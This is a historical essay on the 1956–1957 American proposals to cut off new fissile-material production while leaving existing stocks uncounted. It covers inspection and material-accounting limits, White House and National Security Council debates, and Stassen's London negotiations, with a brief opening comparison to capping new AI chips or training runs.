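# Cutting off new fissile production while leaving existing stocks uncounted: the 1956–1957 proposals and their bearing on AI limits

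## Why new production could be inspected and old stocks could not be counted

In 1956 and 1957 the United States proposed that, from an agreed date, the countries making nuclear weapons put all newly produced fissile material to peaceful uses under international inspection. They would keep their existing weapons, and no government would have to prove how much material it had already made. This kind of ban is called a "cutoff". American officials developed the proposal during 1956, presented it to the United Nations in January 1957 and argued for it that year at five-power talks in London, where the Soviet Union refused it. The idea has been revived several times since, most recently as a treaty that governments have been trying to start negotiating since the 1990s. Capping new AI chips or training runs while leaving existing chips and models alone would be a similar bargain.

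The proposals covered new production but left existing stocks uncounted because inspectors can measure the fissile material a factory is making now, but cannot go back and measure what it made ten years ago. How much that matters depends on how countries make the material and how little of it a bomb needs.

### The material and the plants

Fissile material is plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction (documents of the 1950s usually say "fissionable material"). When a neutron hits a fissile nucleus, the nucleus usually splits and releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. A bomb needs only a small amount of this material. The Hiroshima bomb held about 60 kg of uranium. The Nagasaki bomb held 6 kg of plutonium, of which only about 1 kg fissioned, according to the *Global Fissile Material Report 2010*, a survey by the International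 Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of arms-control experts. Inspectors today assume that one simple bomb of the Nagasaki type takes 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, including manufacturing losses.

Neither material occurs in nature in usable form. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (variety of the atom) that sustains the chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not. The two are chemically almost identical and differ in weight by about 1 per cent, so the only way to separate them is to exploit that difference. "Highly enriched" means at least 20 per cent uranium-235, and weapon designers typically want 90 per cent or more.

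The main method of enriching uranium in the 1950s was gaseous diffusion. A plant pumps a uranium-bearing gas through a porous barrier, and the lighter molecules get through slightly faster. The gain at each barrier is a few tenths of a per cent at most, so the gas has to pass through thousands of them. The American plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, which started up in 1956, had 1,812 stages in three buildings covering 0.36 square kilometres. At its design capacity it drew 2.1 gigawatts of electricity, roughly what two large nuclear power reactors generate.

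Plutonium is made in reactors, where a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron and decays, by way of neptunium, into plutonium-239. The International Panel on Fissile Materials calculates that a kilogram of uranium fuel in a typical production reactor yields only 0.4 to 0.9 grams of plutonium. To extract it, workers at a reprocessing plant dissolve the used fuel in hot nitric acid and draw off the plutonium with a solvent. The fuel is so radioactive that they must do this by remote control, behind heavy shielding. *We can't go on the way we are* (Burr, 2010), a collection of declassified American documents on the cutoff, describes two such plants at Hanford in Washington State. One could take in 12 tons of fuel a day, and the other, which opened in 1956, was more than 1,000 feet long.

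So the plants were large because the physics was inefficient, and they were few because each cost so much in buildings, power and skill. The United States made nearly all its highly enriched uranium at two diffusion plants and its plutonium at two reactor sites. By the middle of the decade it and the Soviet Union were each turning out tonnes of fissile material a year, as *Fissile Material Stockpile Declarations and Cooperative Nuclear Archaeology* notes. An inspector with a right of entry would have known where to stand, and a government that wanted a secret diffusion plant would have had to hide the building and its power supply. (The gas centrifuge, which does the same job and is easier to conceal, became economically competitive only in the 1970s.)

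### Accounting for a plant that is running

Once inside, the inspector's main tool is material accounting: checking that what enters a plant equals what leaves it plus what remains, within measurement error. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, which inspects civil nuclear plants today, sets out the procedure in its safeguards glossary. The operator draws a boundary around the plant, or around one part of it, and measures every batch that crosses the boundary in either direction. At intervals the staff take a physical inventory, which means measuring everything inside. Then they close the balance:

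material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + additions − removals) − closing inventory

Inspectors check the records, take measurements of their own and test how good the operator's instruments are.

If the material consists of countable items, such as sealed fuel rods, the gap between the recorded and measured amounts should be zero, and any other result means a mistake or diversion. In a plant full of liquids, gases and powders, the gap is almost never zero, because material sticks in pipes and filters and measurements vary from sample to sample. The inspector must therefore judge whether the gap is bigger than measurement error can explain.

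Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 990 kg and ends with a measured 195 kg. It should have 210 kg, so 15 kg is unaccounted for, nearly enough for two bombs. The IAEA expects the material balance at a plutonium reprocessing plant to have a standard deviation of about 1 per cent, or roughly 10 kg here. Even if nobody had diverted any plutonium, the plant would therefore show a shortfall or surplus of 15 kg or more about once every seven or eight years.

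The arithmetic alone cannot settle a case like that, but an inspector at the plant can sample the tanks again, recalibrate the scales and check the next balance. The inspector can also use the reactor's power history to work out how much plutonium the fuel ought to contain, since a reactor makes a little under a gram for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day. A reactor running at 250 megawatts, the initial power of the first one at Hanford, would make the 6 kg for a Nagasaki bomb in about four weeks.

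The IAEA's expected error for enrichment plants is smaller, at 0.2 per cent. These standards date from the 1970s and draw on years of operating experience, so nobody in 1957 could have promised them. But they show how accurate the method can be when inspectors are present from the start.

### Accounting for what a plant made years ago

The same equation applies to past output, but the state that owns the material supplies nearly every term. The opening inventory is zero, since the programme began with nothing, and the additions come from the state's production records. The removals are harder to check, because much of that material no longer exists in a form an inspector could weigh. In a set of lecture slides, the nuclear-policy analyst James Acton lists material used in tests, burnt in reactors, lost in waste and lost to radioactive decay. Even if a state has accurate figures for all of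 these, an inspector would have no accurate way to verify them. Acton puts the unavoidable uncertainty at a few per cent of production or more, even with honest bookkeeping.

Governments that later tried to count their own old stocks had the same difficulty. British officials found that many of their early records were gone. In the American accounts, 3 tonnes of highly enriched uranium were missing, which was only 0.4 per cent of production but enough for 150 weapons.

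Physical evidence is more useful for estimating past production of plutonium than of highly enriched uranium. Trace elements in a reactor's graphite change as neutrons pass through it, and according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* (2009), measuring them should give the reactor's lifetime plutonium output to within 3 to 7 per cent. Enrichment machinery holds no comparable trace of how much highly enriched uranium has passed through it, though the depleted uranium left over as waste can give some clues. Physicists developed these techniques decades after the London talks, so an outsider in the 1950s would have had little besides the owner's records.

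Deliberate concealment is a more serious problem than honest error. A government that wanted to keep a reserve could leave it out of its records altogether. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* concluded that inspectors can verify a declared stock at a declared site with high confidence, but that undeclared weapons and material could still exist. To show that a declaration is complete, inspectors would need some way to find what it omits. The full report, the National Academies' *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), describes two: discovering the hidden item itself, or inferring from records and physical traces that something must be missing. A hidden store produces very little evidence, since it needs no power station or supply of ore. Five tonnes of uranium metal would take up about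 a quarter of a cubic metre, although the owner would have to keep it in many separate pieces to prevent a chain reaction.

Specialists of the time recognized counting old stocks as a separate problem. *Inspection for Disarmament*, edited by Seymour Melman (1958) at Columbia University, covered "inventory validation" and methods of clandestine production in separate sections.

### Stock and flow

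Economists would call the existing material a stock, meaning the amount present at a given moment, and new production a flow, meaning the amount added each year. In a bath, the water already there is the stock and the water coming through the tap is the flow. Someone who puts a meter on the tap can measure the water that comes in from then on, but the readings won't show how the bath reached its present level or whether anyone had already removed a bucketful.

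Suppose a hypothetical country has already made 100 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and makes another 10 tonnes a year. Inspectors can reconstruct its past output to within 5 per cent and measure its new output to within 1 per cent. If one weapon takes 25 kg, the uncertainty in the existing stock is 5 tonnes, enough for 200 weapons, while the uncertainty in a year's new output is 100 kg, enough for four.

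| | Past output (stock) | New output (flow) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 100 tonnes | 10 tonnes a year |
| Uncertainty | 5% | 1% |
| Uncertainty by weight | 5 tonnes | 100 kg a year |
| Equivalent in weapons | 200 | 4 a year |

The smaller percentage uncertainty accounts for only a factor of five in that difference. The other factor of ten comes from the size of the stock, which better instruments would not change. The International Panel on Fissile Materials makes the same point about the real arsenals of the United States and Russia, where even a 1 per cent uncertainty in the reconstructed stocks amounts to hundreds of warheads.

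The comparison slightly understates the uncertainty in the flow, because errors add up over the years. If a faulty scale put the inspectors' measurements off by 1 per cent in the same direction every year for ten years, the total error would reach a tonne, or 40 weapons. If the yearly errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the total would be nearer 320 kg, or about 13 weapons. Either figure is well short of 200 weapons, and a series of material balances tends to expose a repeated error in one direction. All these figures measure how much material could go missing before the accounts gave anyone good reason to suspect cheating.

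### The Subcommittee and the admissions of 1955

Governments argued over these questions in the Subcommittee of the United Nations Disarmament Commission. The General Assembly had called for it in November 1953, asking the powers principally involved to seek in private a disarmament agreement they could all accept. Its members were Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Security Council*, a summary of the UN's work, records that they met in London from 13 May to 22 June 1954, and that the Soviet delegate presented a draft with an unconditional ban on weapons of mass destruction and a one-third cut in the great powers' conventional forces within a year. The Western members wanted disarmament in stages, with inspection in place before the weapons were eliminated.

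Within a year both sides had conceded that inspection could not verify the abolition of nuclear weapons. In March 1955 the American delegation told the Subcommittee that accounting for all past production was difficult, which made it doubtful that any foreseeable plan could guarantee the elimination of every weapon. On 10 May the Soviet delegation acknowledged "possibilities beyond the reach of international control" for evading inspectors and making weapons in secret. By August the Americans were treating their earlier disarmament positions as "reserved and inactive", in the words of the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, August 25, 1955* (1955). Later that year Harold Macmillan, then British foreign secretary, argued that it was misleading for the Soviets to concede that evasion was possible and still call for total abolition, as the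 U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Foreign Ministers Meetings* reports. Moscow went on calling for a ban, but nobody had a credible way to verify one, and a limit on future production was the obvious thing to try next. Eisenhower later said, in a remark that Burr quotes, that banning the bomb was not yet technically feasible and that the cutoff was a first step.

A limit on new production alone is an example of grandfathering, which means exempting what already exists from a rule that binds everything made later. Here the exemption spared the owners of existing stocks, and it also removed from the agreement the quantity that inspectors could not count. Two hundred hidden weapons would be decisive in a world that was supposed to have none, but would matter far less between two countries that each openly kept a large arsenal. A cutoff could therefore tolerate a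 counting error that would ruin an agreement to abolish the weapons.

Leaving the old stock uncounted made a cutoff harder to verify. Without an agreed figure for that stock, inspectors would have no total to check against, and any new material that slipped past them could be hidden in it. The Soviet admission had been about secret manufacture, which is as much a danger to a cutoff as to a ban. Verification would therefore depend on watching the known plants closely and finding any that a government had failed to declare.

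## How the cutoff became American policy, March 1956 to January 1957

Eisenhower first offered the Soviet Union a cutoff in a letter of 1 March 1956 to its premier, Nikolai Bulganin, which the White House made public five days later. Much of the *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U. S. S. R* (1956) is about inspection against surprise attack, and the cutoff takes up a single paragraph. If that inspection was working satisfactorily, Eisenhower wrote, the United States would help work out arrangements under which future production of fissile material anywhere in the world would no longer enlarge "the stockpiles of explosive weapons". The offer did not cover existing weapons. He told Bulganin that in the early phases both countries would still have "very extensive military strength, including stocks of nuclear weapons", and that the United States intended to keep its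 own.

At the Geneva summit in July 1955, Eisenhower had suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete military blueprints and photograph each other's territory from the air (the "Open Skies" proposal). Bulganin had proposed inspection teams on the ground, and Eisenhower now wanted both kinds of inspection.

Part of the offer dated from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, in which he proposed that governments contribute uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an international agency for peaceful use. Contributions alone would not have limited anyone's weapons, since a country could give away one tonne and make ten more. In the letter, he suggested combining them with a stop to the production of new weapons material, and argued that the two measures together would reverse the growth of the stockpiles.

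The cutoff had reached the letter through Harold Stassen, whom Eisenhower had appointed in March 1955 as his special assistant for disarmament. Stassen put a version of it to the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior ministers and advisers, on 26 January 1956. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 274th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956) records his proposal that all future nuclear production should go to peaceful purposes, starting perhaps two years after Moscow accepted the Geneva inspection plan. He also listed what the United States would refuse, including any elimination of existing weapons and any halt to nuclear tests. The Council did not approve the plan, but Eisenhower allowed Stassen to draft a speech, improve a draft letter to Bulganin and sound out the British a step at a time.

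John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, wanted to go further. In the State Department's *Letter From the Secretary of State to the President's Special Assistant (Stassen)*, dated 7 February, he pointed out that Stassen's plan would let countries keep making unlimited amounts of material for peaceful use. Dulles preferred to stop all production beyond what civilian users currently needed, partly because that would be easier to inspect. An inspector at an idle plant only has to confirm that it is idle. He also wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to make "major contributions from existing stockpiles", in a ratio to be settled later, to a store under international supervision. In his letter three weeks later, Eisenhower wrote that contributions "could be combined" with the cutoff, but he did not ask for plants to close.

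### A quarrel over wording, and a first try in London

The Atomic Energy Commission, which made the American material and weapons, had supplied the letter's phrase about not increasing the stockpile. Around the beginning of April, its officials noticed that Stassen was using different words. According to minutes signed by the Commission's secretary (McCool 1956), an official named Foster pointed out that a new Stassen proposal would commit all future production to peaceful purposes and also transfer material from past production to the IAEA, which governments were still setting up. Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, said that someone should tell Stassen about the difference.

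The Commission's wording would have let a government keep making highly enriched uranium to fuel submarines, or replace the material it used up in tests, because neither would have increased the stockpile of explosive weapons. Stassen's wording would have ruled out both. His transfers would also have reduced the stock that the Commission had spent a decade building, and they raised the question of how large that stock was.

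Meanwhile, at the Subcommittee's meetings in London, the American delegation presented a working paper on 3 April on the first phase of a disarmament programme. The paper combined the president's nuclear offer with limits on conventional forces, precautions against surprise attack and restrictions on nuclear tests, which a new armaments council would monitor. According to the UN General Assembly's record of its disarmament debate, *Regulation, limitation and balanced reduction of all armed forces and all armaments*, the French delegate Jules Moch later called the plan partial in its timetable but general in its scope. In other words, the Americans wanted to begin on everything at once but would commit themselves only to the first steps. The Soviet delegation, which had just proposed ending thermonuclear tests separately, did not accept the plan, and the session ended in early May without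 agreement.

### Stassen's memorandum of 29 June

Stassen then wrote fuller recommendations and sent them to the president and the members of the National Security Council on 29 June. Two paragraphs set out the nuclear bargain, and the White House (1956) summary of a later conference reproduces them.

In paragraph A he recommended that all states agree to place all production of fissile material after 1 July 1957 under effective international inspection, and to use or store the new material "exclusively for non-weapons purposes". They would install the inspection system promptly and finish it before that date. The proposal was much firmer than the letter to Bulganin, with a deadline a year away, and it kept the broad wording that had bothered the Commission.

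Under Paragraph E, the states that had nuclear weapons on 1 July 1957 would negotiate an "equitable reciprocal transfer" of material from past production to supervised peaceful purposes, in successive instalments. This would reduce the stockpiles, but Stassen gave an assurance that the United States would always keep "a very substantial nuclear weapons capability" in "the foreseeable and conceivable future", as would the Soviet Union and Britain.

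An "equitable" transfer of material would have been hard to verify. Suppose one country has 50 tonnes and another has 20. If each hands over 5 tonnes, inspectors need only weigh what arrives, but the first country's advantage grows from 2.5:1 to 3:1. If each hands over 10 per cent, the ratio stays the same, but inspectors can't confirm the percentage without knowing each country's total, which would require a count of past production that nobody knew how to verify.

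In separate paragraphs, Stassen also recommended ending nuclear tests after the same date and restricting outer space to peaceful and scientific use.

Bulganin had said nothing about the cutoff. He wrote to Eisenhower on 6 June about cuts in Soviet manpower. Eisenhower replied on 4 August in a second *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1956), complaining that "you have never responded to that proposal" and asking Bulganin to consider the cutoff again.

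### The White House conference of 11 September

On 11 September, Eisenhower met the officials who would have to carry out Stassen's plan, including Dulles, Strauss, the defence secretary Charles Wilson and Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Stassen asked only for permission to begin quiet exploratory talks, starting with the British, but the argument that followed was about whether the United States could safely stop making bombs.

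Strauss argued that nobody could complete an inspection system by 1 July 1957. Radford doubted that a reliable one was possible, and later in the meeting he pointed out that production and testing might continue in China. Strauss then said that the United States had to keep stockpiling for at least two more years, particularly for defensive weapons. He said it was now making in a month what it had once made in a year. At that rate, two more years would add as much material as twenty-four years at the old pace, so the cutoff date would largely determine the size of the arsenal that remained.

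Radford supported him. He said the size of the stockpile had a vital bearing on whether the United States would win a global war. The country was short of defensive weapons and needed large stocks at various places around the world, he said, and if it stopped stockpiling within two years, the Chiefs would have to revise all their war plans.

Eisenhower disagreed, and told them that "some other way must be found". He said the economy alone required an alternative, and referred to the worries of his treasury secretary, George Humphrey, about rising expenditure and growing foreign claims on American gold. He also wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to many nations. He thought it would be extremely difficult to stop a country once it had decided to build them, because it would then want more and more for both attack and defence. Towards the end he said that people everywhere were increasingly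 worried about radiation from tests, reacted each time they heard of a new one, and were extremely nervous about what a nuclear war would do.

Eisenhower was arguing that piling up weapons indefinitely had drawbacks that the war plans left out. This did not directly answer Radford's military point, and Eisenhower did not say that the existing stockpile was big enough for the war plans. He had made much the same argument in January, when he told the National Security Council that the country was accumulating armaments because it did not know what else to do for its security.

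Eisenhower also loosened one of his own conditions. In March he had made the cutoff depend on his air and ground inspection system. When Radford and Wilson asked whether Moscow would have to accept aerial photography before any disarmament agreement, he said no. He thought it desirable but would judge other beginnings on their merits. This removed one obstacle to a deal. He concluded that the country had to make an approach to limiting production and tests, but that both measures still required effective, reciprocal inspection to be in place first.

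This conceded a lot to the sceptics. If Radford was right that reliable inspection was impossible, the condition would never be met and production would never stop. When Radford complained that the policy made planning uncertain, Eisenhower told him to plan as though there would be no agreement. Still, the president thought persistence might work. He reminded the meeting that the talks on Austria had looked hopeless a week before the Soviets suddenly accepted that country's independence.

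Dulles and Stassen thought everyone present could readily accept the paragraphs on production, transfers and outer space, and Eisenhower seemed to agree tentatively. Dulles wanted more study of the test ban. Eisenhower told the departments to produce a joint paper by 15 October, with dissents if necessary.

### From a date to a condition

At the September meeting Dulles had suggested replacing Stassen's deadline with 31 December 1957, "or as soon thereafter" as an effective inspection system was in place. Burr reports that on 21 November Eisenhower and his advisers adopted Stassen's proposal on future production as a negotiating position but dropped the calendar date. The cutoff would instead take effect one month after an inspection system was established and working satisfactorily.

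The change met Strauss's objection about timing and protected the United States from having to stop production while the Soviet Union continued unmonitored. But neither government would know in advance how large either stockpile would be when production stopped, whereas a fixed date would have roughly limited both. Under the new formula, both countries could keep producing material while they argued about inspectors, so the country producing it faster had less reason to settle the argument quickly.

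On 5 December, Edmund Gullion, a career diplomat on the White House disarmament staff, wrote a draft position paper that shows how much officials still had to settle. He argued that a cutoff would check Soviet weapons development before it reached a "dangerous peak". Radford had talked about what two more years of production would do for the United States, but the Soviet Union would have the same two years, so Gullion's argument was a reply of sorts.

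Gullion thought British approval essential and expected that Britain might want compensation in "weapons stocks". Britain had tested its first bomb only in 1952, so a cutoff would have come early in its programme, and American material could make up the difference. He asked what "effective international inspection" meant and how to decide which states had "significant military potential" and so needed inspecting. He also left open whether governments would have to disclose their past stocks or let inspectors verify them. Burr traces this last question to Stassen's paper of 29 June. The question follows from paragraph E, since a government could stop production without revealing its total stock but could hardly negotiate an equitable transfer without being asked for that figure.

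The United States gave five proposals to the United Nations in a memorandum dated 12 January 1957, and its representative presented them two days later to the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. They covered fissile material, nuclear tests, conventional forces, objects sent through outer space, and surprise attack. For fissile material, the United States used the broader wording instead of the Atomic Energy Commission's narrower phrase. All future production would go to non-weapons purposes under international inspection.

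The memorandum postponed Gullion's question. According to Burr's summary, once production was under control it would be possible to establish how much countries had made in the past, and so to decide how much each should transfer. The cutoff could therefore start without a count, but the later reductions would require one. The American delegation had stressed the difficulty of that count in March 1955.

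When the First Committee debated the proposals on 25 January, the Australian delegate, a Mr Walker, welcomed the cutoff as a highly significant step that could lead to transfers from past production. The Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, objected that the Americans had avoided the main question of prohibiting nuclear weapons and removing them from national arsenals. Instead, he said, they offered a cumbersome system for inspecting future production. He mentioned several partial measures that the Soviet Union would accept before any general agreement, but he objected to one that left existing weapons in national arsenals.

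### What officials wanted from it

American officials backed the cutoff for several reasons, not all of which supported the same agreement. One was what people then called the "fourth-country problem", the spread of nuclear weapons beyond the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. A cutoff would be a freeze for those three powers, but a country that had no fissile material and promised to make none for weapons could get a bomb only if somebody gave it one. In February 1956 Dulles doubted that other countries would give up nuclear weapons for ever if the three powers kept significant amounts of them indefinitely, and partly for that reason he proposed contributions from existing stockpiles.

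The aim of keeping an American lead, by contrast, was a reason to limit transfers. Humphrey had told the National Security Council in January that nuclear weapons were the country's one great advantage over the Soviet Union, whose larger army could otherwise overrun Western Europe. A cutoff that exempted existing weapons would preserve that advantage, because the American stockpile was larger, but large transfers might erode it. Stassen's assurance in paragraph E was evidently meant for people who thought like Humphrey. More generous transfers would make the proposal easier to justify to countries without the bomb but harder to justify to the Joint Chiefs.

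Access to Soviet territory was also at issue. In January Stassen had opposed any disarmament agreement unless the Soviet bloc were "opened up", and he wanted between thirty and forty thousand inspectors to do it. Dulles predicted that Moscow would never accept so many. He thought that perhaps a thousand inspectors could prevent a surprise attack by watching bombers and missiles, which were easier to find than hidden warheads. Eisenhower doubted that the number of inspectors would decide the matter. But inspection would break Soviet secrecy, which made it valuable to Washington and hard for Moscow to accept. Bulganin had already rejected Open Skies as an intelligence operation.

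Winning public support was the one aim the United States could advance even if the Soviets refused. Dulles said in January that disarmament proposals were "probably an operation in public relations". He did not expect a real agreement until the Russians showed good faith, but he thought the United States would lose its allies if it did not seem to be seeking one. Stassen answered that the best propaganda was a proposal the United States was prepared to carry out.

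Burr concludes that the cutoff was integral to Cold War propaganda, and that the disarmament proposals the two powers exchanged in the 1950s and 1960s were largely non-negotiable. The 1956 records partly support this view, especially Dulles's remark and the instruction to the Chiefs to plan for no agreement. But much of the work they record would have been pointless if the offer had been only a gesture. Gullion worried about how to compensate the British, and Strauss about how many more months of production the air defences needed. Radford warned the Council in January that once the United States had made such an offer, its allies would not let it withdraw from an arrangement that turned out badly. He would have had little reason to worry about that if he had been certain the Soviets would refuse.

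## The terms offered in London, March to August 1957

The proposal that the American delegation took to London in March 1957 would have stopped the production of fissile material for weapons on an agreed date, but governments could have kept making bombs from the material they already had. Over the next five months, American officials and their allies rewrote the nuclear clauses several times, and many of the changes concerned these existing stocks.

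Stassen, who led the delegation, reported the problem to Dulles and other officials in Washington on 20 April, during the Easter recess. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, April 20, 1957* (1957), he said the Russians were worried that the American position set no limit on making weapons from material on hand at the cutoff, and that the British and French were suspicious about it too. He wanted to assure them that the United States did not mean to go on producing "unlimited supplies of new weapons" from its old material.

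Stassen was thinking mainly of the fourth-country problem. He told the meeting that a first agreement would do little to reduce American or Soviet nuclear strength, and that the important thing was to get other countries to sign it and stay out of weapons production. Moch had told him that France would be ready to test a bomb within two years. If it did, Stassen expected Germany to insist on making its own, and nuclear weapons would then almost inevitably spread to many other states. A French government was unlikely to give up its first bomb while the three nuclear powers kept making more.

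Strauss thought the problem was not serious. He said that American fissile material went directly from the production plants into weapons, with no excess. Even the material allocated to allies' power programmes would come out of current weapons production. If he was right, the United States would have no reserve of material outside weapons on the cutoff date, so it would give up little by promising not to make weapons from such a reserve.

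Stassen then asked whether he could offer a limit of two months on making weapons from old material. Strauss wanted to talk to Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, before answering, because the Russians might be able to deduce something sensitive from the limit. He did not explain what, but it would presumably have hinted at how long the Americans took to turn new material into a bomb. For example, a country that made 12 tonnes of highly enriched uranium a year, took two months to turn each batch into weapons and kept no surplus would have 2 tonnes in the pipeline at any moment, enough for 80 weapons at 25 kg each. A rival that knew the delay and had a fair estimate of yearly output could work out how much was in the pipeline.

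### The approved paper and the memorandum to Zorin

On 23 May, Eisenhower told the National Security Council that some kind of halt in the arms race was an absolute necessity, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 324th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957). Stassen told the same meeting that he thought he could work out a cutoff with the Soviets if it came with a partial suspension of nuclear tests. Eisenhower settled a new American position at the White House on 25 May, and Stassen's delegation then assembled the president's decisions into a single paper, the State Department's *Memorandum From the Delegation to the Subcommittee* (1957).

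Less than a week later, Stassen gave his Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, a different document, which the State Department has published as Stassen's *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation to the Subcommittee* (1957). Dulles's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1957), sent on 4 June, gives the date as 31 May. Dulles told Stassen that the memorandum had "exceeded your authority both as to substance and procedure". Allied governments were also angry.

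Stassen had already defended himself in a telegram of 2 June, *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (Stassen 1957). He argued that he had not presented any American proposals, but had only handed over the text of an informal talk to avoid translation errors. In his *Letter From the President's Special Assistant (Stassen) to the Secretary of State*, he added that he had made no new commitments and had stayed carefully within his instructions.

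Dulles's telegram did not list the terms he objected to. The nuclear clauses in the two documents share most of their structure but differ in their dates and numbers.

The cutoff date had been slipping since Stassen first proposed 1 July 1957. The British, who had started making weapons late, cared a good deal about the timing. *Report to Western European Union Council*, a Foreign Office brief of February 1957 (CVCE 2014), states that Britain's support depended on a compromise formula for the date, which Eisenhower had not yet approved. In London the Americans then proposed to have inspectors in place by 1 March 1958.

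The paper of 25 May postponed the cutoff again. It assumed that the treaty would take effect in July 1958 and that the inspection system would take until July 1959 or later to install. The cutoff would come a month after that. Strauss had asked in September 1956 for at least two more years of stockpiling, and this schedule would give him nearly three.

Stassen offered Zorin a date about four months earlier than Washington's estimate. Inspection would be in place by 1 March 1959, and the cutoff would follow a month later, "or as soon thereafter as possible". He still presented this as a concession, because the Soviet proposal of 18 March had put the end of weapons manufacture in a second stage, in 1959, and Moscow had not responded to the 1958 date the Americans had proposed. Both sides would have gained another year of production.

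At a meeting with Stassen on 27 April, Zorin had objected that policing a production halt would mean close control of a country's entire atomic economy, as the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* records. Stassen now wrote that the United States wanted only a "comparatively simple" system, with inspectors at the places where governments produced and used fissile material and at stockpiles of material produced after the cutoff.

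Those are the places where material accounting works best. But the description left out existing stocks and any search for undeclared plants. The American plan included aerial and ground inspection against surprise attack, which might have turned up a diffusion plant. As a fallback, though, the Americans would have accepted a first inspection zone mostly in the Arctic and far eastern Siberia.

The approved paper was stricter than the two-month limit Stassen had suggested for the loose material that had worried everyone in April. After the cutoff, the three nuclear powers would transfer to peaceful purposes any fissile material "not already contained within nuclear weapons". Stassen put the same clause in his memorandum and called it a clarification. Using Strauss's argument, he told Zorin that the United States did not expect to have any appreciable amount of such material at the cutoff.

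Read literally, the clause would have covered everything in the pipeline, including a plutonium core on a workbench. It would also have been hard to enforce, because neither document required governments to declare their weapons, and the "blueprints" of military forces that the approved paper called for excluded nuclear weapons. Inspectors could have weighed the loose material that a government handed over, but they would have had no way to check a claim that the rest was already inside bombs.

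Around 8 June, officials in Washington produced the *Department of State Position Paper*, a tidier version of the whole American position, which Eisenhower went over a few days later. It dropped the promise to hand over unused material. A note allowed governments to use whatever they had on hand at the cutoff to finish "weapons in course of manufacture", and to rebuild and maintain the weapons they had. A government that saw the date coming could start as many weapons as its workshops would hold and then claim the right to finish them.

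### The right to rebuild old weapons

American officials insisted throughout on the right to refabricate existing weapons, rebuilding them into new designs with the same fissile material. At a meeting in Dulles's office on 17 May, they told Stassen to specify that the cutoff did not rule this out, according to Greene's *Record of Actions and Decisions Taken at a Meeting* (1957). The paper of 25 May mentioned the right twice, once under the cutoff and once under the transfers.

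Stassen gave Zorin two main reasons for refabrication. The United States might want to turn its existing bombs into weapons that spread less radioactive material, or into weapons for shooting down attacking aircraft. The second reason would have pleased Admiral Radford, who had complained in September that the country was short of defensive weapons. Refabricating old bombs could make up at least part of the shortage without any new plutonium or uranium.

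The Atomic Energy Commission was already doing a lot of this work, perhaps more than Eisenhower liked. Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1957) records that on 15 May, while approving the Commission's programme for the next year, Eisenhower asked Strauss about old types of weapons that were remodelled and then went out of service. He wondered whether the country had reached the stage of "overrefining" them. Strauss promised a review.

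Because countries could refabricate their existing weapons, a cutoff would limit the total amount of material in weapons but not their number or quality. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb, for example, would make roughly two simple bombs at 25 kg each. None of the American drafts of 1957 capped the number of weapons, so a country with better designers could have enlarged its arsenal for years without breaking the agreement.

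A ban on tests would have slowed this down, because designers need tests to be confident in a new weapon. Strauss said on 20 April that a complete ban would end American weapons development, since the scientists would drift away from the laboratories. But under the paper of 25 May, the Americans offered only to suspend testing for 12 months from the start of the treaty, after which the United States would resume unless the parties had agreed otherwise. On the estimated dates, the suspension would run out at about the time the cutoff began. From then on, the United States could have tested new designs and built them from material made before the cutoff.

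Stassen's memorandum also differed slightly on testing. He offered Zorin a ten-month test suspension and called the cutoff "inseparable" from it. An international Board of Control could then order the suspension to continue, or limit the size and fallout of later tests. This concession may have been smaller than it looks, because under the approved paper the board could take no significant decision without both the American and the Soviet vote. If Stassen had the same rule in mind, the United States would have kept a veto over any extension.

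### A fixed ratio in place of a count

The other part of the bargain was the transfer of material from past production. The January memorandum had based the size of each country's transfer on a later count of what it had produced. The paper of 25 May avoided that count by fixing the ratio of American to Soviet contributions in the treaty.

Inspectors would then need only a scale to weigh each delivery and a laboratory to test its composition. The paper required material "of comparable analysis", meaning similar in composition. A hundred kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent contains 90 kg of uranium-235, but the same weight at 20 per cent contains only 20 kg.

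Eisenhower approved a ratio of 55 for the United States to 45 for the Soviet Union, with equal shares as a fallback if the Soviets insisted on them. Moscow might have insisted on equal shares, even though that meant giving up more, because a smaller share would have implied that it was behind the United States. In February 1955, a speaker in the Supreme Soviet had said that the Soviet Union was level with the United States in making hydrogen weapons, if not ahead.

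Stassen quoted that speech to Zorin and used it as a basis for bargaining. He first suggested there was a case for the Soviet Union providing half the material and the United States and Britain together providing the other half. He then said that the United States would treat the British share separately and split the rest equally with the Soviet Union. If the Soviets felt that the Americans should give more because they had proposed the scheme, he would accept a split of 53 percent American to 47 percent Soviet.

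Stassen gave the example of a 200 kg transfer in 1960, with the United States giving 106 kg and the Soviet Union 94 kg. Under the approved ratio the figures would have been 110 kg and 90 kg, and equal shares would have been 100 kg each. So if he exceeded his authority on this clause, it was by asking the Soviet Union for more than Washington had approved as an opening offer.

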